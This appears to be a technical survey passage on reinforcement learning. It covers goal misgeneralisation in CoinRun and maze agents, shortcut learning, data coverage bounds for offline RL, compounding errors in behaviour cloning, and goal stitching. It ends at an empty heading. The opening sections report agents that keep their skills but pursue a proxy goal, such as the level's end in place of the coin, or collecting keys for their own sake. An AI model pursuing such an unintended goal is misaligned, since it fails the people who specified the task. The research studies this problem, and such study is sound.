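All of this evidence comes from three tiny environments designed to produce the problem. Suau and colleagues leave open how often it occurs in realistic settings, and *Breaking Habits* draws no conclusion about whether advantages help in more complex environments.

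### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The agent that slides on the ice still walks efficiently, but to the wrong exit. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied failures of this type, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They contrast these with capability failures, where the agent gets stuck or acts incoherently. In their experiments the misleading correlation came from the training levels, whereas in the Frozen T-Maze the agent's own behaviour created it.

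Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, the platform game in which the coin is always at the far right. They trained PPO agents on the game, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. By default, they trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Earlier CoinRun agents had needed far fewer levels to perform as well on new levels as on training levels, but here all the training levels had the coin in the same place.

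Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them. However, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that the internal state of their own CoinRun agents did not seem to represent the coin at all. They were testing whether an agent could avoid the error by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which is difficult if the agent's internal state is the same whether or not the coin has moved.

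Langosco and colleagues found related failures in three maze games:

- **A fixed location.** A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a larger region near the corner during training helped, but the agent went on using location as a cue until the region was quite large.
- **Colour against shape.** An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
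- **A means to the goal.** An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

Identifying the exact goal an agent has learned is hard. PPO trains two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor walked through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "move right", while the critic's values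 fit "be at the wall".

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. It compares two explanations of a trajectory: that the policy is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule from observations to actions. If the policy earns little reward in the new environment and the first explanation is more probable, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that trajectories leading to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 for trajectories that wandered at random until they met a memorised path. The experimenters constructed these trajectories by hand, and the calculation becomes impractical in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

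### Why training reward cannot separate the goals

Suppose that two reward functions, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level", give the same rewards on every training trajectory. The returns, value estimates and policy updates are then also the same, so training on one reward is the same computation as training on the other, however long it continues. When the coin moves, the agent's behaviour depends on which pattern the network and the algorithm learn more readily. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be the simpler pattern, or the one that gives more frequent feedback. For example, keys are a more frequent target than chests, even when only chests give reward.

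Behaviour cloning has the same weakness, although it uses no reward. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) divides what a robot observes into factors $u$ that matter for the task and factors $v$ that do not, such as the background. Shortcuts can arise when the two are correlated in the training data, so that

$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v).$$

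Large robot datasets often combine many smaller ones. If one laboratory records only drawers against a white wall and another records only cups against a grey one, the wall is enough to identify the task. The paper proves that low diversity within the smaller datasets and large differences between them both lead to shortcut learning.

A policy may learn the wrong goal even when a few training examples separate it from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy (a substitute goal, such as reaching the corner). If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$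 below the best possible. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy, which will then fail wherever distinguishing levels are common. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it does not model which policies a network tends to learn.

In their experiments with PPO, the fraction needed to prevent the failure varied by task, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In one maze, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and about 10% of training levels had to place it elsewhere before agents reliably looked for the cheese. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

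Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that give rare levels more weight in training. A policy's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner. The methods estimate regret during training, store high-regret levels and train the agent on them. The most flexible method also edits stored levels to make similar ones. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mixture of the available levels.

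When 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, all these methods prevented the failure in the corner maze, while ordinary training did not. When the experimenters gave the most flexible method the true best return for each level, it worked in all three games at every non-zero fraction of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. When the method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents there rarely achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimates were too low.

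Choosing levels by regret also requires levels that distinguish the candidate goals, or edits that can create such levels, and a reward that is correct on them. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) considers an agent trained in the game of that name, only on levels with the coin on the right. The agent then continues learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, but without rewards. The paper suggests that the agent could work out the two candidate goals and show a person an example of success under each. The person's choice, a single bit of information, would identify the correct goal.

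### Goals that last from earlier training

Many agents train on several tasks in turn, so the goals they pursue may depend on earlier tasks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a new maze every episode. Some agents then trained on a different object. Combining 12 objects in the first stage with up to 8 in the second gave 108 agents, and another 190 trained with a distractor object that had no effect on reward.

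Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first over 100 episodes. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been training goals. Most of these choices had no correct answer, since training had never rewarded one object over the other. The agents were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. These scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

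Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the outcome depended on the combination. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. This may help explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

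Agents kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. Training on a red diamond and then a red cross strengthened the preference for red, but the preference for crosses ended up much weaker than in an agent trained only on the red cross. The agent could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had less need to learn the shape. The order of training made a difference when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they did not.

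### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young tried to predict these preferences without running the agents, using a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with a list $w$ of ten numbers and simulates how training would change $w$. An object's features form a vector $\phi$ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The agent's value for the object is $v = \phi\cdot Sw$, and if it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. The matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others.

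For each training stage, the method adjusts $w$ in small steps that make reaching the goal more likely. A term with weight $\tau$ keeps the modelled agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Without a distractor, a stage that runs to completion has a simple result:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^{2}}\;S^{\top}\phi_g.$$

Here $\phi_g$ describes the goal and $v_g$ is its value before the stage begins. Training raises the goal's value to $1/\tau$ and then stops. If an earlier stage has already given the goal some value, training has to raise it less, so the goal's new features gain less.

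We can work through the example of the red diamond and the red cross using the published values of $S$. The table gives each feature's value as a multiple of $1/\tau$, starting from $w=0$ for simplicity.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The formula reproduces all the effects the experiments found with these goals. The cross has a higher value than red after training on the red cross alone, while red has a higher value than the diamond after training on the red diamond alone. With both stages, red becomes stronger, the cross gains much less than it would alone, and the diamond keeps nearly all of its value. Similar effects occur in animal conditioning, where an established cue can block learning about a new one, and Brown and Young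 drew on a model from that field.

The method has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which of two objects an agent reached more often in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure was 79.0% when Brown and Young rescaled the results to exclude episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both percentages come from the data used to fit the method, but overfitting seems to have been slight. The average prediction error was 0.151 on the fitted data and 0.153 on held-out training histories, where 0 is perfect and uniform guessing scores 0.368. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

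Knowing the earlier stage helped. A version that used only the last stage was right in 77.3% of pairs, ten percentage points less than the full method. Knowing the order of the stages added little, since a version that treated them as simultaneous was right in 87.1%. The order effects seen in the experiments may explain only a small part of the differences between agents, or the method may not capture them well.

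Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they could not measure how much preferences vary between repeated runs. All the agents used PPO and the same type of convolutional network, which earlier research had found to favour shape over colour, so the ranking of features may differ in other networks. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals that depend on how features combine.

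## How data coverage limits what can be learned

An agent that learns a shortcut has often seen the relevant parts of its environment, but never in situations that distinguished the right cue from the wrong one. A small set of trajectories can also omit parts of the environment entirely. The theory of this problem is most developed in offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset is fixed.

### A measure of coverage

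Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a target policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting less because of discounting. Let $d^{b}(s,a)$ be the probability that a step drawn from the data-collecting process has that state and action. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)},$$

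where 0/0 counts as 0. The coefficient is 1 if the target policy itself collected the data, and it is infinite if the target policy needs a step that the collecting process never takes. States that the target policy avoids do not affect it.

Earlier theory usually required a bound on this ratio for every possible policy, so the data had to cover even the states that only bad policies visit. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, required the bound only for the optimal policy, a much weaker condition that a dataset of expert demonstrations can meet.

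Suppose the best route through a maze uses a side passage that the collecting policy enters in 2% of its trajectories. The best policy enters it every time. If both policies reach the passage after the same number of steps, the ratio there is 1/0.02, or 50. The coefficient is finite, but a small dataset may still contain no trajectory that enters the passage. The probability that 20 independent trajectories all miss it is $0.98^{20}$, about 67%. This probability falls below 5% only with 149 or more trajectories.

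If no trajectory enters the passage, no algorithm can determine where it leads without a further assumption, for example that it resembles other passages the agent has explored. Suppose two mazes are identical except for the reward at the end of the passage, which is 1 in the first maze and 0 in the second. The familiar route earns 0.5 in both. Trajectories that never enter the passage look the same in the two mazes, so a learner trained on them must enter it with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected return is then below the best possible by $(1-p)/2$ in the first maze and $p/2$ in the second. These shortfalls add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more, whatever the value of $p$. Fitting a world model to the same trajectories would not determine the reward either.

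### How much data is enough

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an upper and a lower bound on the data an offline learner needs. Let $S$ be the number of states, $C^{\star}$ the coefficient for the optimal policy and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable shortfall in expected return. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, both bounds equal

$$N \approx \frac{S\,C^{\star}}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

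recorded steps. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter.

The upper bound guarantees that one particular algorithm reaches the target with high probability once it has this much data. The guarantee holds when the numbers of states and actions are finite, the algorithm is given the reward function, and each recorded step is an independent draw from $d^{b}$. The algorithm does not need $C^{\star}$ as an input.

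The lower bound uses the same sampling assumptions but applies to every algorithm. Its proof uses a family of difficult environments. In all but one state, one of two actions is slightly more likely to keep the agent where the rewards are, and the better action varies from state to state. The data rarely include these states, yet the test starts in them. A nearly optimal policy would have to choose the better action in most of them, and no algorithm can identify those actions reliably from too little data.

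Rashidinejad and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed differed by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) closed this gap, apart from logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues also show that, for episodes of $H$ steps, about $H^3SC^{\star}/\varepsilon^2$ independent trajectories are enough, again ignoring a constant and a logarithm. For a maze with 100 cells, episodes of 20 steps, a coefficient $C^{\star}$ of 50 and an acceptable shortfall of 10% of the maximum return, the formula would give 10 million trajectories if the constant were 1. A real maze should need far fewer, because its moves have predictable results and seeing the side passage once may be enough. The bound is so large because it must also hold for environments where every action has random consequences that the learner can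 estimate only by repetition.

Much less data can be enough when nearly all of it comes from an expert. Rashidinejad and colleagues analysed contextual bandits, which are problems with one-step episodes. With at least two states, and leaving out logarithms, the best achievable shortfall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^{\star}-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}.$$

The first term comes from noise in the reward estimates and disappears when $C^{\star}=1$. The second comes from states where the best action never appears in the data, so it remains even with perfect demonstrations.

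Simple imitation can do better still, but only when good behaviour is common in the data. In a problem with a single state, the error from choosing the most frequent recorded action shrinks exponentially with $N$ if the best action makes up more than half of the data, but the method can fail completely if its share is below half. In the maze, an agent that imitated the most common choice would walk past the side passage however many trajectories it had.

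### How a cloned policy drifts

A cloned policy may leave the states its demonstrations cover, even when those demonstrations are excellent. Its actions determine which states it sees next, so one mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it is likely to make more. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed these compounding errors and derived a bound on the performance loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

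The reasoning is short. Suppose that along the expert's own paths, the clone picks a different action with average probability $\epsilon$ per step. Over $H$ steps, it makes a mistake in at most a fraction $H\epsilon$ of episodes. If each step pays at most 1, a mistake can cost at most $H$. The expected loss is therefore at most

$$J(\pi^{\star})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;H^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^{\star}$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the clone. In an episode of 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% could cost up to 10 points out of 100. At an error rate of 1% the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The bound assumes that the clone never recovers, which is realistic for a humanoid robot that falls over but not for a car that drifts slightly within its lane.

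Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revisited the quadratic bound. They agree that three states are enough to build an environment where an error rate of $\epsilon$ really costs about $H^2\epsilon$. They argue, however, that the horizon need not have this effect on the number of demonstrations. They analysed cloning that maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, which is common practice. They assumed a deterministic expert, a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert, and one set of parameters for all time steps. With $n$ demonstrations and a total reward of at most $R$, the loss is then of order

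$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear. If every step can pay 1, then $R=H$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically.

The explanation is simple when all the candidate policies are deterministic too. Suppose a candidate would depart from the expert's actions at some point in a fraction $p$ of episodes. It matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$, by the same calculation as for the missed side passage. This probability does not depend on episode length. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that any such candidate matches all the demonstrations is at most $|\Pi|(1-p)^n$, which is small once $p$ is well above $\log|\Pi|/n$. A policy that matches them all loses at most $R$ in each episode where it departs from the expert.

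This guarantee is still weak when demonstrations are few. With a million candidate policies and 20 demonstrations, we can be 95% confident only that a surviving policy departs from the expert in at most 57% of episodes.

The dependence on the horizon also returns when the assumptions change. If the policy has separate parameters for every time step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$, and the loss can again be quadratic in $H$. If the expert acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with $H^2$ even when time steps share parameters. Foster and colleagues show that cloning can avoid this growth if a single wrong action reduces the return only slightly.

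DAgger, an older remedy that also relies on recovery, lets the learner act and has the expert label the states the learner reaches. Its loss is guaranteed to be at most of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$, where $\mu$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over. This bound grows linearly with the horizon $H$ when $\mu$ is small, but quadratically when a mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, asking the expert in this way cannot improve on log-probability cloning when the parameters are shared.

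They also cloned trained agents in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and in the Atari game BeamRider. After they adjusted for episode length, the loss did not grow with the horizon, and in BeamRider it fell slightly. These results cover new episodes from the expert's usual starting states, so they don't show how well a robot would do if it started in a posture missing from the demonstrations.

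### Why value learners overestimate

A learner that estimates values can improve on the behaviour in its data, but it is prone to a different error. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose average rewards are 1 and 0, where each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset contains many samples of the better action and one sample of the worse. Picking the action with the higher observed average gives the wrong answer whenever the single sample is higher than the better action's average. With a large dataset, this happens about 16% of the time, and adding more samples of the better action does not reduce the error rate further.

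Having many rarely tried actions makes the problem worse, because one of them is likely to get the highest estimate by luck. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that choosing the action with the highest estimate can lose nearly 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, even when the best action makes up about 91% of the data, however large the dataset is.

Q-learning can also spread the error between states. Its update uses the highest estimated value among all actions in the next state, including those that never appear there in the data. A neural network still produces values for these actions, and taking the maximum favours overestimated ones. Repeated updates carry the inflated value back to earlier states, and an offline agent cannot correct it by trying the action.

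The usual answer is pessimism, which lowers the estimates that rest on little data. For a choice among $A$ actions, Chen and colleagues subtract the penalty

$$b_a=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}$$

from the average reward of action $a$, where $N_a$ is the number of times it occurs and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. Suppose that the better action has 999 samples, the worse has one, and $\delta=0.05$. The penalties are about 0.10 and 3.19. The single sample would now have to exceed 4 for the worse action to win, which happens less than once in 40,000 datasets.

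For longer tasks, the algorithm behind the upper bound subtracts a similar penalty in every value update:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-b(s,a),\;0\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat T$ gives the transition frequencies in the data. The penalty $b(s,a)$ shrinks as the state and action occur together more often, and an action that never occurs gets a value of 0. The agent therefore prefers routes that the data support, which keeps it from pursuing rewards that don't exist but also from exploring the side passage. It is guaranteed to do nearly as well as a policy that the data cover.

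Neural network methods rarely count visits directly. Among the common ones, BCQ considers only actions that are plausible given the data, CQL adds a training term to counter overestimated values, and IQL estimates the value of good actions without evaluating any that are missing from the data.

### Offline agents on new levels

When the test uses new contexts, the theory gives no guarantee. The context is part of the state, so every state of a new maze is missing from the data and the coefficient is infinite. The same is true when the test pairs a start and a goal that never occur together in the data. Any success then depends on how the agent's network generalises to unseen states.

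In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 16 Procgen games. For each game, they trained a PPO agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps and recorded a million steps of its play. They trained six offline methods on these recordings, chose settings using 50 other levels, and tested on 100 episodes from further unseen levels. The methods were behaviour cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL and two that use transformers. One transformer clones actions from the episode's history, and the other, the Decision Transformer, also takes a target return as input.

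Behaviour cloning had the highest average score on new levels in 12 of the 16 games, though some of its leads were tiny. The table shows seven games, with scores on training levels first and on new levels second.

| Game | Cloning | BCQ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 8.27 / 4.91 | 2.19 / 0.87 | 1.89 / 0.98 | 5.22 / 2.33 |
| Heist | 7.78 / 2.42 | 3.96 / 0.48 | 3.74 / 0.44 | 5.02 / 0.58 |
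| Maze | 9.00 / 4.46 | 7.78 / 2.48 | 7.34 / 3.04 | 7.48 / 2.68 |
| Miner | 12.36 / 7.85 | 8.30 / 1.46 | 6.98 / 2.21 | 8.48 / 1.66 |
| Bossfight | 7.16 / 5.87 | 7.40 / 6.53 | 8.57 / 8.13 | 8.45 / 7.62 |
| Fruitbot | 27.35 / 21.18 | 14.68 / 11.54 | 19.42 / 16.99 | 27.51 / 25.22 |
| Starpilot | 20.91 / 17.69 | 25.94 / 22.21 | 26.36 / 22.42 | 24.11 / 22.88 |

At least one value-based method beat cloning in Bossfight, Fruitbot, Starpilot and Bigfish. Across all 16 games, every offline method did worse than the online PPO agents on both training and new levels. In Heist, even cloning scored below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play on new levels, although the two studies may have used different levels.

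Much of the value-based methods' deficit already appeared on the training levels. CQL scored 1.89 on Climber's training levels, where cloning scored 8.27, so its poor result on new levels is not mainly a failure to generalise. The Miner results look more like overfitting, since IQL fell from 8.48 on training levels to 1.66 on new ones. Imitation alone does not prevent this, as the transformer that cloned actions from the episode's history fell from 11.10 to 1.53.

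Cloning did best overall on new levels even when the demonstrations were imperfect, a setting where offline reinforcement learning should have an advantage. Mediratta and colleagues tested this by mixing the expert's play with play from an earlier version of the expert that scored half as much. Cloning had the highest average in nine games. When they trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, the value-based methods matched or beat cloning in most games, as earlier research had found, so faulty implementations are less likely to explain the other results.

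They suggest that value-based methods do badly because they avoid unfamiliar actions, which leaves them with poor choices when everything is unfamiliar. A cloned policy does what worked in the most similar training state. They did not test this explanation, and the four games where value-based methods won show that avoiding unfamiliar actions does not always hurt performance.

In the bachelor's thesis *Closing the Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning with WSAC-N*, Museur (2024) found a similar ranking in a small four-room maze. Behaviour cloning beat a value-based method that penalised uncertain estimates, even when the data came from a mediocre policy.

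### More data or more varied data

Mediratta and colleagues also compared two ways of improving a dataset. In the first, they kept the dataset at 1 million steps and increased the number of levels from 200 to as many as 100,000. Scores on new levels rose clearly for all methods, while scores on training levels changed little. In the second, they kept the 200 levels and increased the data from 1 million to 10 million steps. Scores rose only slightly on both kinds of level, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

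The first comparison changed the agent that produced the data as well as the data's variety, because the experimenters trained a new PPO agent for each number of levels and recorded its play on those levels. An agent trained on 10,000 levels may behave more generally than one trained on 200, and so be a better example to copy. Also, a million steps spread over 100,000 levels is ten steps per level, too few for a whole episode of most games, so many of those levels probably never appeared in the data.

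The second comparison does not have this problem, and Museur's thesis supports it. Cloning on three or nine times as much data from the same 40 starting configurations made no clear difference to performance on unseen configurations. More steps can still help when the original dataset is very small. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has to find and buy a product matching a written description, scores improved markedly between 100 and 500 trajectories and changed little from there up to 10,000. The larger WebShop datasets also contained more descriptions, so that experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of variety.

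### Uneven pessimism

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the amount of pessimism matters less for generalisation than whether it is consistent between situations that call for the same behaviour. If they are right, reducing the penalties that make a policy cautious may not fix poor generalisation.

The example is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene does not change which torques the joints need, so the correct Q-values are the same in every orientation. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, a quarter-turn apart, and is tested with the shoulder anywhere on the circle.

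Suppose that training lowers the values of some actions by the same amounts in all four positions. The network can still learn that orientation is irrelevant, and the best action still has the highest value in positions between the four. If the data instead cover one position well and another poorly, the reductions differ between positions, and the network has to learn differences between orientations that do not exist in the task. The best action may still have the highest value in each training position, but the network applies these false differences to new positions, where they can change which action ranks first.

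Weltevrede and colleagues prove two theorems about infinitely wide networks trained to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. If the values respect the symmetry and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the policy is very likely to be optimal in the new contexts, however large the pessimism is. There are also problems where the policy fails in new contexts under mild but uneven pessimism, yet succeeds under much stronger pessimism that is applied evenly.

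They then tested networks of ordinary size on the arm, where the best possible return is about 1. The level of pessimism is the largest amount by which any value falls below the true one.

| Level of pessimism | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Uneven, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Uneven, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

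The columns for 0.1 and 1 are the clearest evidence, because the agents with uneven values performed perfectly in training at those levels but still did worse in new positions. At level 10 they also failed in training, so the drop to 0.23 is not due to poor generalisation alone.

In these tests the experimenters chose the values themselves. In a second experiment, IQL learned from recorded data that covered only one shoulder position. With expert data it scored 0.49 in the test. Adding copies of the data rotated by quarter-turns raised this to 0.94, and also adding a consistency loss raised it to 0.98. The consistency loss is an extra training term that penalises the policy for responding differently to a state and its rotated copy, whether or not the response is correct. The corresponding scores were 0.34, 0.68 and 0.96 with data of mixed quality, and 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85 with data from a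 poor policy. The consistency loss improved on the rotated copies only slightly with expert data but clearly with mixed or poor data, which fits the argument. But an agent that has seen only one position could also fail elsewhere because it lacks examples, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of uneven pessimism.

The argument could explain some of the Procgen results, since play recorded from one agent covers some levels and situations much better than others, but nobody has shown that it does. Procgen levels are not rotations of one another, and the remedy requires knowing in advance which situations are equivalent.

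### Trajectories, states and contexts

People often call a dataset small or large without distinguishing between the numbers of trajectories, distinct states and distinct contexts. In a maze with 100 cells, for example, a direct walk might take 20 steps and pass through 20 cells.

| Dataset | Steps | Trajectories | Distinct states | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same walk 1,000 times | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
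| One long wander | 1,000 | 1 | up to 100 | 1 |
| One walk in each of 20 mazes | 400 | 20 | 400 | 20 |

With more independent trajectories, the data are less likely to miss something that happens in only a few episodes. The number of independent trajectories is also the sample size in Foster and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning. But if the policy collecting the data never varies, additional trajectories add no new routes.

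The distinct states in the data, and the actions tried in each, determine which value estimates the data can support. A single long trajectory that wanders through a grid is a poor example to imitate, but Q-learning could use it to find good routes between many pairs of cells.

The number of distinct contexts in the data determines how much can be learned about how mazes differ. The third dataset has the fewest steps, but it is the only one with any information about these differences. However, it contains only one route through each maze, so it has no information about what to do after leaving that route. Exploring the same maze further never adds a context, although a new context always adds new states.

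## Reaching goals never paired with the starting state in the data

A recorded trajectory demonstrates more than one task, because it shows how to get from each of its states to every later one. A trajectory of ten distinct states contains 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 such start–goal pairs, so ten trajectories with no states in common contain 450. But their 100 states form 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs, so the data demonstrate only about 4.5% of the tasks possible between these states.

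Adding more trajectories of the same kind lowers this percentage, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of trajectories. A hundred trajectories contain 4,500 of the 999,000 possible pairs, or 0.45%.

Some of the remaining pairs have no solution, for instance if the only route leads backwards through a one-way door. Others become solvable when trajectories meet. If two trajectories cross at the fifth state of each, an agent can start at any of the four earlier states on one and continue to any of the five later states on the other, which adds 20 solvable pairs in each direction. If all ten trajectories pass through the same fifth state, the number of solvable pairs rises from 450 to 2,250. Trajectories that only come close can have the same effect if the agent can easily move from one to the other.

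Solving these extra pairs requires stitching. Researchers also use this word for finding a better route between a start and a goal that do occur together, but that helps only if the recorded routes are poor. In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) call the ability to reach new goals "goal stitching" and point out that it helps even when every recorded trajectory is optimal.

### A route that no trajectory contains

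Ghugare and colleagues explain why imitation cannot be relied on for such pairs. They assume that several policies $\beta_h$ collected the data, where $h$ stands for whatever distinguished them, such as their goals or their human operators. Each trajectory comes from one policy, and the dataset does not record which. Cloning all the data together, without goals, gives the mixture policy

$$\beta(a|s)=\sum_h \beta_h(a|s)\,p(h|s),$$

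where $p(h|s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ that came from policy $h$. By a classic result, this policy visits each state as often as the collecting policies do on average. It might seem to follow that it also produces the same start–goal pairs, but a counterexample with five states shows that it does not.

The available actions are "up" and "right". Two policies each collect half of the data. One starts in state 2 and goes up twice, through state 3 to state 5. The other starts in state 1 and goes right twice, through state 3 to state 4. States 4 and 5 are final.

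Each policy accounts for half of the visits to state 3, so the mixture policy goes up or right from there with equal probability. Starting from state 2, it therefore ends in state 4 half the time. No recorded trajectory goes from state 2 to state 4, because the first policy always ends in state 5 and the second never visits state 2. The data contain both steps of this route, but in separate trajectories.

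The mixture policy ignores goals and reaches state 4 only by chance, so it does not solve the task. Its purpose is to define which pairs count as a test. If $f(s,g)$ is the success rate of a goal-conditioned policy from start $s$ to goal $g$, the gap in combinatorial generalisation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim\beta_h}[f(s,g)]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim\beta}[f(s,g)].$$

The first term averages over pairs from the collecting policies' trajectories and the second over pairs from the mixture policy's trajectories.

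More data from the same policies cannot supply the missing pairs. The side passage in the earlier coverage example appeared in 2% of trajectories, so a large enough dataset would almost certainly include it. But the pair of state 2 and goal 4 has zero probability under both collecting policies. Even with infinite data, cloning determines what the policy should do in state 2 for goals 3 and 5, but not for goal 4. A new collecting policy that sometimes turned right after coming from state 2 would supply the pair.

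### Success for the wrong reason

A cloned network still outputs some action for the missing pair, and that action may be correct by chance. Ghugare and colleagues tested this with the Decision Transformer, which they adapted to take a goal instead of a target return. In a five-state environment of the same kind, three of ten training runs produced a network that reached the goal never paired with the starting state. Those three networks learned to go up from the starting state whatever the goal was, while the other seven learned to go right whenever that goal was set, whatever the state. Both rules fitted the training data, so which one a network learned depended on chance differences between runs.

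The researchers then made the collecting policies act randomly in two of the states, so that the correct action there also depended on the goal. All ten runs failed. In a seven-state environment, the same change reduced successful runs from ten to zero. Success on an unseen pair is therefore weak evidence of stitching unless the test rules out such shortcuts.

### More data and deeper networks

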